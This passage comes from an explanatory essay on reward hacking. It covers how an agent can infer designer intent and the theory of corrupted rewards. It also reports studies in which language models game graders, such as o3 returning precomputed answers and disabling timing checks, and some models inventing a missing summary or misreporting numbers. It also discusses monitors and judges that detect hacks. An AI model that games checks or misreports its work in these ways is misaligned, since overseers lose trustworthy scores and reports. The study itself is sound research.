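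The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People can usually generalise from one outcome to others. Someone who learns that the designers objected to a second box can guess what they would think of a third. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that this generalisation helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together.

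In one example of exploit setup, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. The reward is good evidence that the utility company wants fewer outages under its current safety rules, but very poor evidence that the company would accept weaker rules to get them.

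Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a reward containing very little information can improve on having no informed agent, provided something limits how hard the agent optimises it. They also suggest letting the agent collect more information after it starts work, for example by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Active inverse reward design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a way to choose such questions. In its example, Alice wants an agent to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. The agent has not wrongly chosen an overnight flight, so she never penalises them, and later it wrongly chooses one.

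Ordinary inverse reward design uses Alice's final reward only as evidence that the $7 flight was best. In the active version, Alice chooses between two rewards, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 one shows that avoiding a night flight matters more to her than saving $2. At each stage, the method selects the question whose answer should give the most information about the true reward.

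Such comparisons can reveal much more than a single choice. Picking the best of four rewards gives one of four possible answers, but a designer who compares them two at a time can eventually rank all four in one of 24 possible orders. In simulations, as few as five questions about small sets of rewards led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. However, a program that followed the assumed likelihood answered the questions, so the simulations do not show how well people would answer.

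The method also can't learn about a feature that is missing from the training environment. If the designer of the box task sees only one-box grids, their choice between the per-box and once-only rewards won't reveal what they think of a second box. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by having the robot propose new environments. After the designer writes a reward, the robot looks for an environment where knowing the designer's preferred behaviour would most narrow down the true reward.

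The researchers tested this with 14 robotics experts on a simplified driving task. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed with random environments or ones that looked difficult. In some of the proposed environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which did not break any of the researchers' scoring rules.

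Proposing a two-box grid in this way would move the designer from the first case in the worked example to the second. But He and Dragan draw their proposals from environments available during development, and they say the method works best if those environments cover everything the robot will meet later. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), combines queries with the cautious planning used in Lavaland.

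### What the inference takes for granted

The figure of 0.881 depends on assumptions that an evaluator would often have to guess. The table changes one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Probability of intent B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.881 |
| The rationality parameter is 0.5 instead of 2 | 0.622 |
| There is only a 10% chance that the designer thought of the second box | 0.538 |
| There is an 80% chance that the designer copied a per-box reward from an earlier project | 0.542 |
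| Intent B has a prior probability of 0.1 | 0.451 |

Inverse reward design assumes we know which environment the designer had in mind, but designers rarely record it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and found that only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Researchers who leave out these details are unlikely to have listed the situations they had in mind. When an automated pipeline generates the environment, nobody may have pictured it.

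The method also assumes a fairly competent designer. For all eight of the driving papers whose authors described their process, the designers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent's behaviour was satisfactory. This partly supports the assumption, since a reward that survives such a process should work where the designers tested it. But the likelihood treats mistakes as random, with worse ones less common. People also make systematic errors out of habit, such as by copying an old reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't include these.

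How well designers write rewards depends partly on the task they face. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write either one reward for several environments or a separate reward for each. Their method then combined the separate rewards, treating them as evidence of a single true reward. Across a gridworld and a robot-arm task, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8 per cent smaller.

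The prior matters most when the reward is weak evidence, and it is not obvious whose beliefs the prior should represent. Researchers usually take it to be the agent's uncertainty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund et al., 2026) instead treats it as the designer's. The paper assumes that designers could specify their preferences given enough time, but don't know what the specification will be until they do the work. On that view, the designer may be as unsure as the agent about the second box.

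The same paper notes that people have often shaped an environment before an agent arrives, so its state carries information about what they want. The camera in the box task is an example. A designer who wanted as many boxes as possible would have little reason to end the episode when the camera detects one going in. If that rule is ten times as likely under intent A as under B, the probability of B falls from 0.881 to 0.425.

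Someone also has to list the candidate intents. Suppose the designer wants one box in the hole and the camera's view kept clear for a guard. Neither A nor B includes the clear view, so no amount of evidence about the reward can lead the agent to this intent. Adding more candidates helps only if the evidence can distinguish them. *IR³* (2026), which tries to recover the reward behind a trained language model's behaviour, acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same policy.

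Another problem arises when the model that interprets the reward is also trained on it. In Lavaland, training did not change the calculation that inferred the designer's intent, but a language model would interpret the reward using the same network that training modifies. Suppose a model considers the designer's intent before each action and earns a point per box. It earns more when it concludes that the designer wants both boxes than when it stops at one, so training reinforces that conclusion whether or not it is true. The reward has then partly shaped the model's interpretation, so using that interpretation as evidence of intent is again circular.

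A separate interpreter that training does not change would avoid this, but it needs reliable information. In the study of iterative reward design, a model judged clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. An agent might also interfere with the signal the interpreter receives. A 2017 result cited in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that the true reward can be impossible to learn when rewards are corrupted.

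### When the reward is all that was intended

When researchers use an Atari game only to compare learning algorithms, a high score may be all they intend the agent to achieve. Under the definition, nothing the agent does within the game is then an exploit. Changing the stored score from outside the game would still be an exploit, because it would make the comparison meaningless.

The reward alone cannot show that a researcher has this purpose, because someone who only needs a score for comparing algorithms could write either the per-box or the once-only reward. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what the researchers say they are measuring and what they conclude from the scores.

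*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. They also wrote two simple control programs that earned a comparable reward on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. These may be valid ways to score if the designer wants to compare learning algorithms, but if the designer wants a robot that walks, turning round to hop backwards would be exploit setup.

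Scores were better evidence on some benchmarks than on others. The researchers rated whether policies had completed their tasks, and the correlation between these ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on Meta-World, which includes simple robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. These figures are rough because there were only two raters.

Language models now also write many of the rewards. In Eureka, one of the systems in the study, a model writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each and keeps the one whose agent gets the best benchmark score. In one round on the button task, the best of eight rewards produced an agent that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. Inverse reward design would treat the winning reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, but Eureka selected it for its benchmark score.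 The inference would therefore identify a high score as the goal, and the score reflects what people wanted only as well as the benchmark's designers captured it.

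## How can an agent act on intent it cannot observe?

Treating the reward as evidence of the designers' intent often gives only a probability that they would object to a step. This uncertainty is a more serious problem for an agent than for an evaluator, because the agent has to decide now whether to take the step, while the evaluator can classify it later or not at all.

### Judging a step and choosing one

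An evaluator can usually see the whole trajectory, has time to ask questions, and can exclude a disputed case, as Princeton did with the faulty airline tasks. An agent in the middle of a task cannot avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice and the designers may object to that too.

An observer who sees the first push in Camera Dropbox can't tell which plan it belongs to, but an agent that plans ahead already knows. The agent doesn't know the designers' view of the second box, which the researchers could use to classify every episode but kept from the agent.

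A criterion can classify behaviour correctly without helping an agent decide what to do. "Buy shares that will go up" correctly describes a good investment, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. A developer can judge the agent's steps and train it on those judgments, so that the agent doesn't have to apply the criterion itself. But the agent still has to guess when it meets a case unlike the ones the developer judged.

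### The corrupted-reward theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how badly an agent can do when the reward it sees may be false. In their model, each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It sees only the observed reward:

observed reward in *s* = *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*)).

The corruption function *C* can leave a state's true reward unchanged or replace it with any other value. Corruption includes broken sensors and hijacked reward signals, but also ordinary badly written rewards. With one such reward, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

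Regret is the true return an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Its worst-case regret is its regret in whichever possible world suits it least. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

In other words, the best possible agent can at most halve the worst-case regret of an agent built to fail.

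The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. The corruption function changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so its true returns add up to the number of steps.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot could bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes may be the false one. Suppose it always observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.5 in the kitchen, and it has 100 steps. In one world the designers want it only to shower, and in the mirror world they want it only to bake:

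| What the robot does | True return if the designers want showering | True return if they want baking | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shower | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Spends half its time in each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The robot can do no better than divide its time equally, and its worst-case regret is still half the maximum. Walking to the shower raises its observed return in both worlds. The walk is legitimate preparation if the designers want showering and setup for an exploit if they want baking, but the robot's observations are the same in either case.

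Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. Designers rarely reward the exact opposite of what they want, and the theorem does not address how likely such a world is. But it shows that an agent needs either an assumption about how the reward can go wrong or another source of information.

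Assuming that corruption is rare is not enough. Suppose that at most two of 100 risky states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the worst case. This includes an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence, as in inverse reward design. The agent explores and then settles in the state that looks best, which in the worst case is corrupt. It never discovers the mistake, because it learns about a state's reward only by being in that state.

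### Ways round the theorem

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful, watch what people do, or learn from stories. They prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it gets a report on every state from at least one place known to be safe. If it doesn't know which places are safe, it can still learn the true reward as long as at most *q* places are corrupt and it gets reports on each state from more than 2*q* places. If *q* is 2, for example, reports from five places are enough, since at most two can be wrong and the other three will agree.

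This approach works well against faulty sensors, which give the robot wrong readings only in particular places. But a designer who has misunderstood the task will give the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling errors in human judgement probably requires different assumptions.

Another solution is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If a fraction *f* of the states is corrupt, then under the same assumptions a well-chosen threshold limits its regret per step to

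1 − (1 − √*f*)².

That is about 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt and 0.19 if one in 100 is.

The method depends on corrupt states being rare among those with high observed rewards. In Camera Dropbox, only exploits return more than 1, so an agent that chose at random among plans above that threshold would always choose an exploit. Everitt and colleagues also point out that many different plans can get their reward from the same corrupt state, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. They describe a version that samples plans with different sources of reward, but it is impractical because it has to evaluate every policy first.

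### Watching the designers

An agent could also study the people who wrote the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, because it doesn't show which of their actions are mistakes. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns preferences into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations fit it. If a designer writes the per-box reward for the box task, for example, all of these explanations fit:

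| What the designer wants | How the designer chooses a reward |
|---|---|
| As many boxes in the hole as possible | Sensibly |
| One box in the hole | Sensibly, but without thinking of the second box |
| As few boxes in the hole as possible | By picking the worst reward available |
| Nothing in particular | By writing this reward whatever the goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the designer for longer doesn't help, since they already assume that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

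Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior does little to rule out the strange ones. Someone who wants the opposite of a goal, and always chooses what serves them worst, behaves exactly like someone who has the goal and chooses sensibly. The perverse explanation is barely longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses the goal and the way of choosing. Explanations in which the person wants nothing may even be simpler than the true one, which has to describe real human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true explanation would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the true explanation is more complex but do not prove it.

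People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an agent would need them too.

This result only partly undermines the designer-intent definition. To decide about the second box, an agent needs to know only what the designers would say if someone showed them the exploit, not everything they prefer. What they would say is a fact about their behaviour. But if intent means what designers would want if they understood the exploit, their answer counts only when they do understand it, and an agent can't tell a considered answer from a mistaken one from behaviour alone.

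### What language models have to go on

A gridworld agent has little evidence of its designer's intent besides its reward. A language model also has instructions, code comments, professional conventions and a lot of training text about what people usually want. Much of this works as decoupled feedback, since a model can learn that people object to invented results without inventing any itself. The training text may also supply the assumptions people share when they judge what others want.

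METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts the boat-racing agent with modern language models. The agent had no general knowledge of what a race was for, so it couldn't have known that it was reward hacking. Modern language models can explain which behaviour is undesirable and why.

In METR's first example, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation the scoring system used to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times.

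On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks did match the user's intention. METR suggests that models may treat some tasks as games where finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. The ten answers also concern a single plan, and METR asked for them afterwards. They show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it considered the conflict before acting.

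General knowledge also has limits. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, warns that agents can't be relied on to recover or apply requirements that the written materials leave out. A model may be able to infer from general knowledge that almost nobody wants a fabricated result, but not why a particular airline restricts basic economy bookings.

### Knowing the intent and acting on it

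A model that can identify the designers' intent may still act against it. METR added different instructions to the fine-tuning task that o1-preview had cheated on and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR knows of only one similar hack by the people it paid to attempt its tasks, but these people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

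The blog post *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a replication in which a model acting as judge found hacking in all ten of o3's runs on the same task. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model and couldn't copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced hacking to three runs in ten, but the hacking returned when the prompt resembled a casual request from a colleague. The samples were small and the post did not repeat METR's question about intent, but o3 seems to have responded more to the threat of a penalty than to information about what the designers wanted.

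Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested knowledge and behaviour separately. They gave each model a supply of objects, such as gold rings, and told it to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. A model that handed over one ring could claim to have complied, but the user probably wanted more.

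In a separate multiple-choice test, 11 of the 14 models always answered that the user wanted more than one object. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was one of them, yet it gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials (66 per cent). It usually did so whether the objects were cheap or expensive, and even when it had 10,000 of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, but the Qwen models tended to give more than one object, so models that understood the request did not always exploit the loophole.

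Choi and colleagues also used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the conditions. Each rule appeared in two versions with the payouts swapped, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would average 50 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than any other proprietary model, though its score stayed far below 100. It always recognised that its opponent would want it to get fewer points.

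The results from a version about tax law were less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said in only 38 per cent of cases that the government would prefer the client to pay more, and several models argued that lower taxes might help the economy. A model that believes this may see no conflict between reducing the client's tax and doing what the government wants.

In all of these tests, the prompt gave the model a goal that competed with the other party's. Whoever wrote the instruction to keep the rings might have wanted this result. The study therefore shows that a model can understand a user's intent and still follow a different goal, but it doesn't show that a model will do this without being instructed to.

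Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found a similar gap in newer models that had not been told to favour one party over another. They gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on new data. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. Another model then checked the runs that two judges had both classified as hacks. For six of the seven agents, it found signs of awareness in at least 88 per cent of these runs.

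That figure overstates how often the agents recognised a conflict with the designers' intent, because it includes runs where an agent only described the shortcut as a successful strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 77.9 per cent of its hacks and explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in only 1.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 per cent of its hacks but still submitted the solution. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not reduce hacking, which occurred in 56.3 per cent of runs with this step and 55.6 per cent without it.

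OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could write a report after its answer, listing the explicit and implicit instructions and stating whether the answer had followed them. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a hack did not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model's knowledge was trained separately from its behaviour. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled each sentence with the required word count, then admitted in the report that the first did not appear to have 12 words.

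When OpenAI deliberately used a reward the model could exploit, its answers became less accurate while its reports became more accurate. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Almost all of these failures involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. The reports are therefore least reliable when the designers' intent is unclear.

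*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes reward hacking as typically blind, meaning that the model does not know it is departing from what people expect. It contrasts this with models under pressure that recognise a rule and construct a justification for breaking it. The evidence from METR and OpenAI suggests that a model can also reward hack knowingly.

Training may affect how models use what they know. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later versions exploited their instructions 32 to 170 per cent more often. They also mentioned more often that they could get a high score without doing the task. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier versions struggled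 to make progress in the more complicated tests.

### Act, abstain or ask

Suppose an agent is trying to do what the designers want, but there is a 0.3 chance that they would object to a step. The step is worth 1 to them if they don't object and costs them 5 if they do. The agent has three options:

- Acting is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.
- Abstaining is worth 0.
- Asking first, and acting only if they approve, is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, minus the cost of asking.

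The designers would probably approve, but the agent still shouldn't act without asking. With these stakes, acting is better than abstaining only if the chance of an objection is below 1/6. The value of a question also depends on that chance:

| Chance of an objection | Acting | Asking, before its cost | Highest cost at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
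| 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | −4.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A question is worth little when the agent is already nearly sure of the answer. It is also worth less if the designers may answer wrongly. If they are wrong one time in ten, asking in the original example is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.48, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

An agent that only maximises reward would calculate differently. If the step earns a reward of 1 whether or not the designers object, acting earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Asking earns 0.7 on average, because the designers would stop the step three times in ten. The agent could correctly estimate the chance of an objection and still act, so a model can answer METR's question correctly and still hack.

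The agent can sometimes postpone the decision, because many preparatory steps are useful for more than one plan. In Camera Dropbox, it can push the first box into the bottom row without knowing whether the designers want a second box in the hole. It needs to know what they want only once its next move would help the exploit and not the intended plan. The agent can't postpone the decision for other steps, such as disabling a proof checker.

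### When there is nobody to ask

In most training episodes, nobody is available to answer an agent's questions. Some instructions also forbid asking. In BaitBench, for example, Prasad and colleagues told agents never to pause and ask a human whether to continue. An agent that can't ask has to act or abstain, and it can abstain only if the task gives it an acceptable way to do so.

In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete several tasks described in text files, but one file was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the grading program, which checked only that each answer existed and had the right format, then invented a summary of the missing article. When the prompt told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of such inventions fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 per cent.

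A command that let models give up was less effective in two sets of coding problems with faulty tests. Across all three settings, permission to give up greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI and xAI models, but it had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their exploits. ImpossibleBench found a similar difference between OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 4.1.

Giving abstention a value of 0 also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That assumption is reasonable for an agent deciding whether to submit a dubious answer, but not for one that controls a hospital's backup power. An agent that can't be sure it has a safe default faces the same problem as the robot choosing between the shower and the kitchen.

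If the agent can't ask beforehand, it may still be able to report what it did. Suppose a quick report lets the designers reverse the step, which reduces the harm from 5 to 1. Acting and reporting is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, which is better than abstaining. Reporting suits many benchmark exploits, where the main harm is that someone believes a false score. It doesn't help when the harm is irreversible, and OpenAI says its model's reports "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it".

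### The cost of caution

An agent that abstained whenever it had any doubt would leave much useful work undone. If the chance of an objection is 0.02 and the stakes are as before, taking 100 such steps is worth 88 on average, after subtracting 10 for the two expected objections. Refusing them all is worth nothing. If each question subtracts 0.2, asking about every step is worth 78, so even asking can be too cautious.

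Excessive caution also rules out good strategies that nobody has considered, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go, a mistaken experiment loses at most one game. If an unwanted step does as much harm as a welcome one does good, acting is better than abstaining whenever the chance that the designers will object is below one half. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, that chance has to be below one in 100. An agent that underestimates the harm will therefore act too often, even if it correctly estimates the chance of an objection.

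## How consistently is the criterion applied, and how much depends on it?

A developer can train an agent on judgements about its behaviour only if different judges would reach much the same verdicts. Several studies from 2026 compared people's and language models' judgements of whether a run contains reward hacking, and most report high agreement. But they mainly tested whether judges recognise listed or planted exploits, which is easier than deciding what a designer meant.

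### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two judges agree can be misleading when hacks are rare. Suppose each judge calls one run in ten a hack, choosing at random. Both will say "hack" in 1 per cent of cases and "honest" in 81 per cent, so they agree 82 per cent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

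Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each flagged runs at random at their usual rate. Kappa is about 0 for judges who flag at random and 1 for judges who always agree. If the two judges above agreed on 91 per cent of runs, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

### Agreement about coding runs

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them free of hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations from a list of 54 kinds of hack. Three software engineers judged whether each conversation was realistic, whether it contained a hack and, if so, which kind. They accepted about 81 per cent of the conversations. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on whether there was a hack and 0.82 on its kind. The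 engineers rejected more conversations in subjective categories, such as complexity gaming, where an agent deliberately writes inefficient code.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used real runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, attempted programming-contest problems. GPT-5.4 sorted most of the runs into eight categories, and simple rules labelled the rest. A human annotator who had not seen the labels then checked 305 runs, using a language model to help read the code. The annotator and the labels agreed in 97.0 per cent of cases (kappa 0.94) on whether a shortcut had occurred, but in only 78.5 per cent on the exact category. Many of the mismatches were between hard-coding, where a program prints the expected answers, and special-casing, where it treats the visible test inputs separately from all others. A developer who penalises every shortcut equally can ignore that difference.

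The judges disagreed in nine cases about whether a shortcut had occurred. In two, GPT-5.4 was wrong, because a program that always printed the same answer was correct for every input. In five, the model had edited the test file, and the annotator did not think the edit counted as a shortcut. The last two were borderline special-casing. In most of these cases, the judges differed over what should count as a shortcut rather than over what the program did.

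### Planted exploits

In BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues knew in advance what the exploit in each task would look like, because they had planted it. They could also score every solution on fresh data without the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6 per cent of them (kappa 0.87), but less often on one of the three tasks:

| Planted shortcut | Agreement | Kappa |
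|---|---|---|
| Records from the same source appear in the training and test data | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Test examples are near-copies of training examples | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Labels are random, so only fitting the public test can raise the score | 86.4% | 0.52 |

In the last task, Claude labelled 11.7 per cent of runs as hacks and GPT-5.4 labelled 21.0 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 72 per cent agreement at those rates, so their actual agreement of 86.4 per cent gives a fairly low kappa. Prasad and colleagues say the two judges allowed for different amounts of noise.

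This is hard to judge because comparing several models and keeping the best is ordinary practice in machine learning, but here it can produce a good score by chance. The smallest version of the task has 20 public test examples, and a model that guesses at random gets at least 12 right about 25 per cent of the time. If an agent tries ten such models independently and keeps the best, it will reach 12 about 95 per cent of the time.

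The final program may look normal. Both judges called 41 runs of this task hacks, and in every one they relied on evidence from the course of the run, not from the submitted code. The steps they cited typically covered about half of the run, so an overseer who looked at one step at a time would have had little evidence.

Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human judgements, mostly on difficult cases. After they set aside the unclear ones, each model matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 cases. When the two models agreed, they matched the human verdict in 18 of 23 cases. These figures do not measure accuracy on typical runs, but they show that two models can agree on a verdict that a person would reject.

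*Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses a program instead of a judge to detect exploits. Its test set, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds planted exploits to text-based games such as Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word. One exploit is a file containing the answer, and the program flags the agent as soon as it reads that file. The program can't be wrong about whether the agent opened the file. But the Wordle instructions do not forbid reading other files, and the paper acknowledges that an agent may open one out of curiosity. Models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it forbade hacking. Some of the flagged behaviour may therefore have come from uncertainty about what was allowed.

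### Why judges can agree when intent is unclear

Written rubrics replace the designers' intent with a list of behaviours. The TRACE list includes writing more lines of comments than of code, using very long variable names and repeating code instead of writing a loop. Two engineers can easily agree that a file has too many comments, but the extra comments are reward hacking, rather than just poor style, only if the score rewarded comments and the designers did not want it to.

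In the HackTrace experiments, Jiang and colleagues prompted the model to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". When the model could not edit the test file, they also told it that printing the expected outputs counted as success. They still classed printing the outputs as a shortcut, because they defined shortcuts by the designer's objective, a general solution, rather than by the prompt. Someone who took the prompt as the designers' intent would say that the model did as it was told. When the researchers removed the permission from this version, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from about 22 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

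The HackTrace labels could be consistent because the researchers had already decided this question. Anyone writing a rubric also has to choose between the readings of "departs", and judges who share the rubric can agree even if that choice is wrong. For example, two judges who followed the airline benchmark's answer key would agree that the agent should cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel.

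The selection of cases also makes agreement easier. Deshpande and colleagues instructed Claude to make each hack "clearly present and detectable", then excluded conversations the engineers rejected and cases of high disagreement. If the final 517 are the 81 per cent that passed, the engineers rejected about 120, with more of them in the subjective categories. In BaitBench, the judges were told which shortcut had been planted in each task and could see how each solution scored on fresh data. Their agreement shows that models can recognise a known exploit, but not that they would agree about an unfamiliar strategy without that information.

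Judges may also agree because they make the same mistakes. The three best models on TRACE agreed with one another in 90.9 per cent of cases (kappa 0.81). Yet GPT-5.2, the best of them, scored only 45 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, and 63 per cent when it could compare several conversations.

Some of the missed hacks raise questions of intent. Models often called a run honest because the user had accepted the result. Deshpande and colleagues count this as an error. That is reasonable if the user did not notice the shortcut, because approval based on a misunderstanding is weak evidence of what the user wanted. The models also tended to treat badly written solutions as poor engineering rather than hacks. This is harder to call an error, because slow or clumsy code looks much the same whether an agent wrote it to exploit a score or couldn't do better.

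Even one person's verdict can depend on how closely they read. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which a grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference between the reported and actual numbers changed what its solutions did.

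### Do the labels cover early steps?

For exploit setup, judges would need to label an early step separately from the hack it makes possible. None of the four studies fully does this:

| Study | What receives a label | Treatment of early steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | The whole conversation | No separate label |
| Jiang and colleagues | The final program and test file | No separate label, and no label for changes the model later undoes |
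| Prasad and colleagues | The submitted solution | Judges can note earlier misuse as a "process concern" |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | A single action | A program flags some early actions, but with the same label as the exploit |

The BaitBench rule matters most in the task with random labels. Agents often read the public test answers, against their instructions, and used them to choose between models. The judges did not call this reward hacking if the final solution contained no leaked answers and scored close to chance on fresh data. Under the designer-intent definition, reading the answers would be exploit setup if it raised the expected public score, even in a run where it made no difference. The benchmark's hacking rate therefore leaves out some exploit setup.

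TextArena comes closest to labelling the setup for an exploit. It flags opening the answer file, which earns no reward until the agent submits the answer. But an agent that reads the file and then plays honestly gets the same label as one that copies the answer.

Jiang and colleagues count attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones. When the model could edit the tests, it attempted a shortcut in 16.3 per cent of the runs used for evaluation, but the shortcut passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones in only 2.2 per cent. A developer whose definition covered only successful exploits would therefore miss most of the attempts. However, a failed attempt is not the same as a setup step, because the label describes the files at the end of the run.

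They also built a monitor that reads the model's internal states while it writes. One version compared two runs on the same problem and predicted which would end in a shortcut. It was right about 79 per cent of the time when the model had written a tenth of its last turn, and 99 per cent of the time by the end of the turn. These scores show how well the monitor predicts the outcome, but not whether what the model has written so far is legitimate preparation or exploit setup. None of the four studies measured whether judges agree on that before they know the outcome.

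### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

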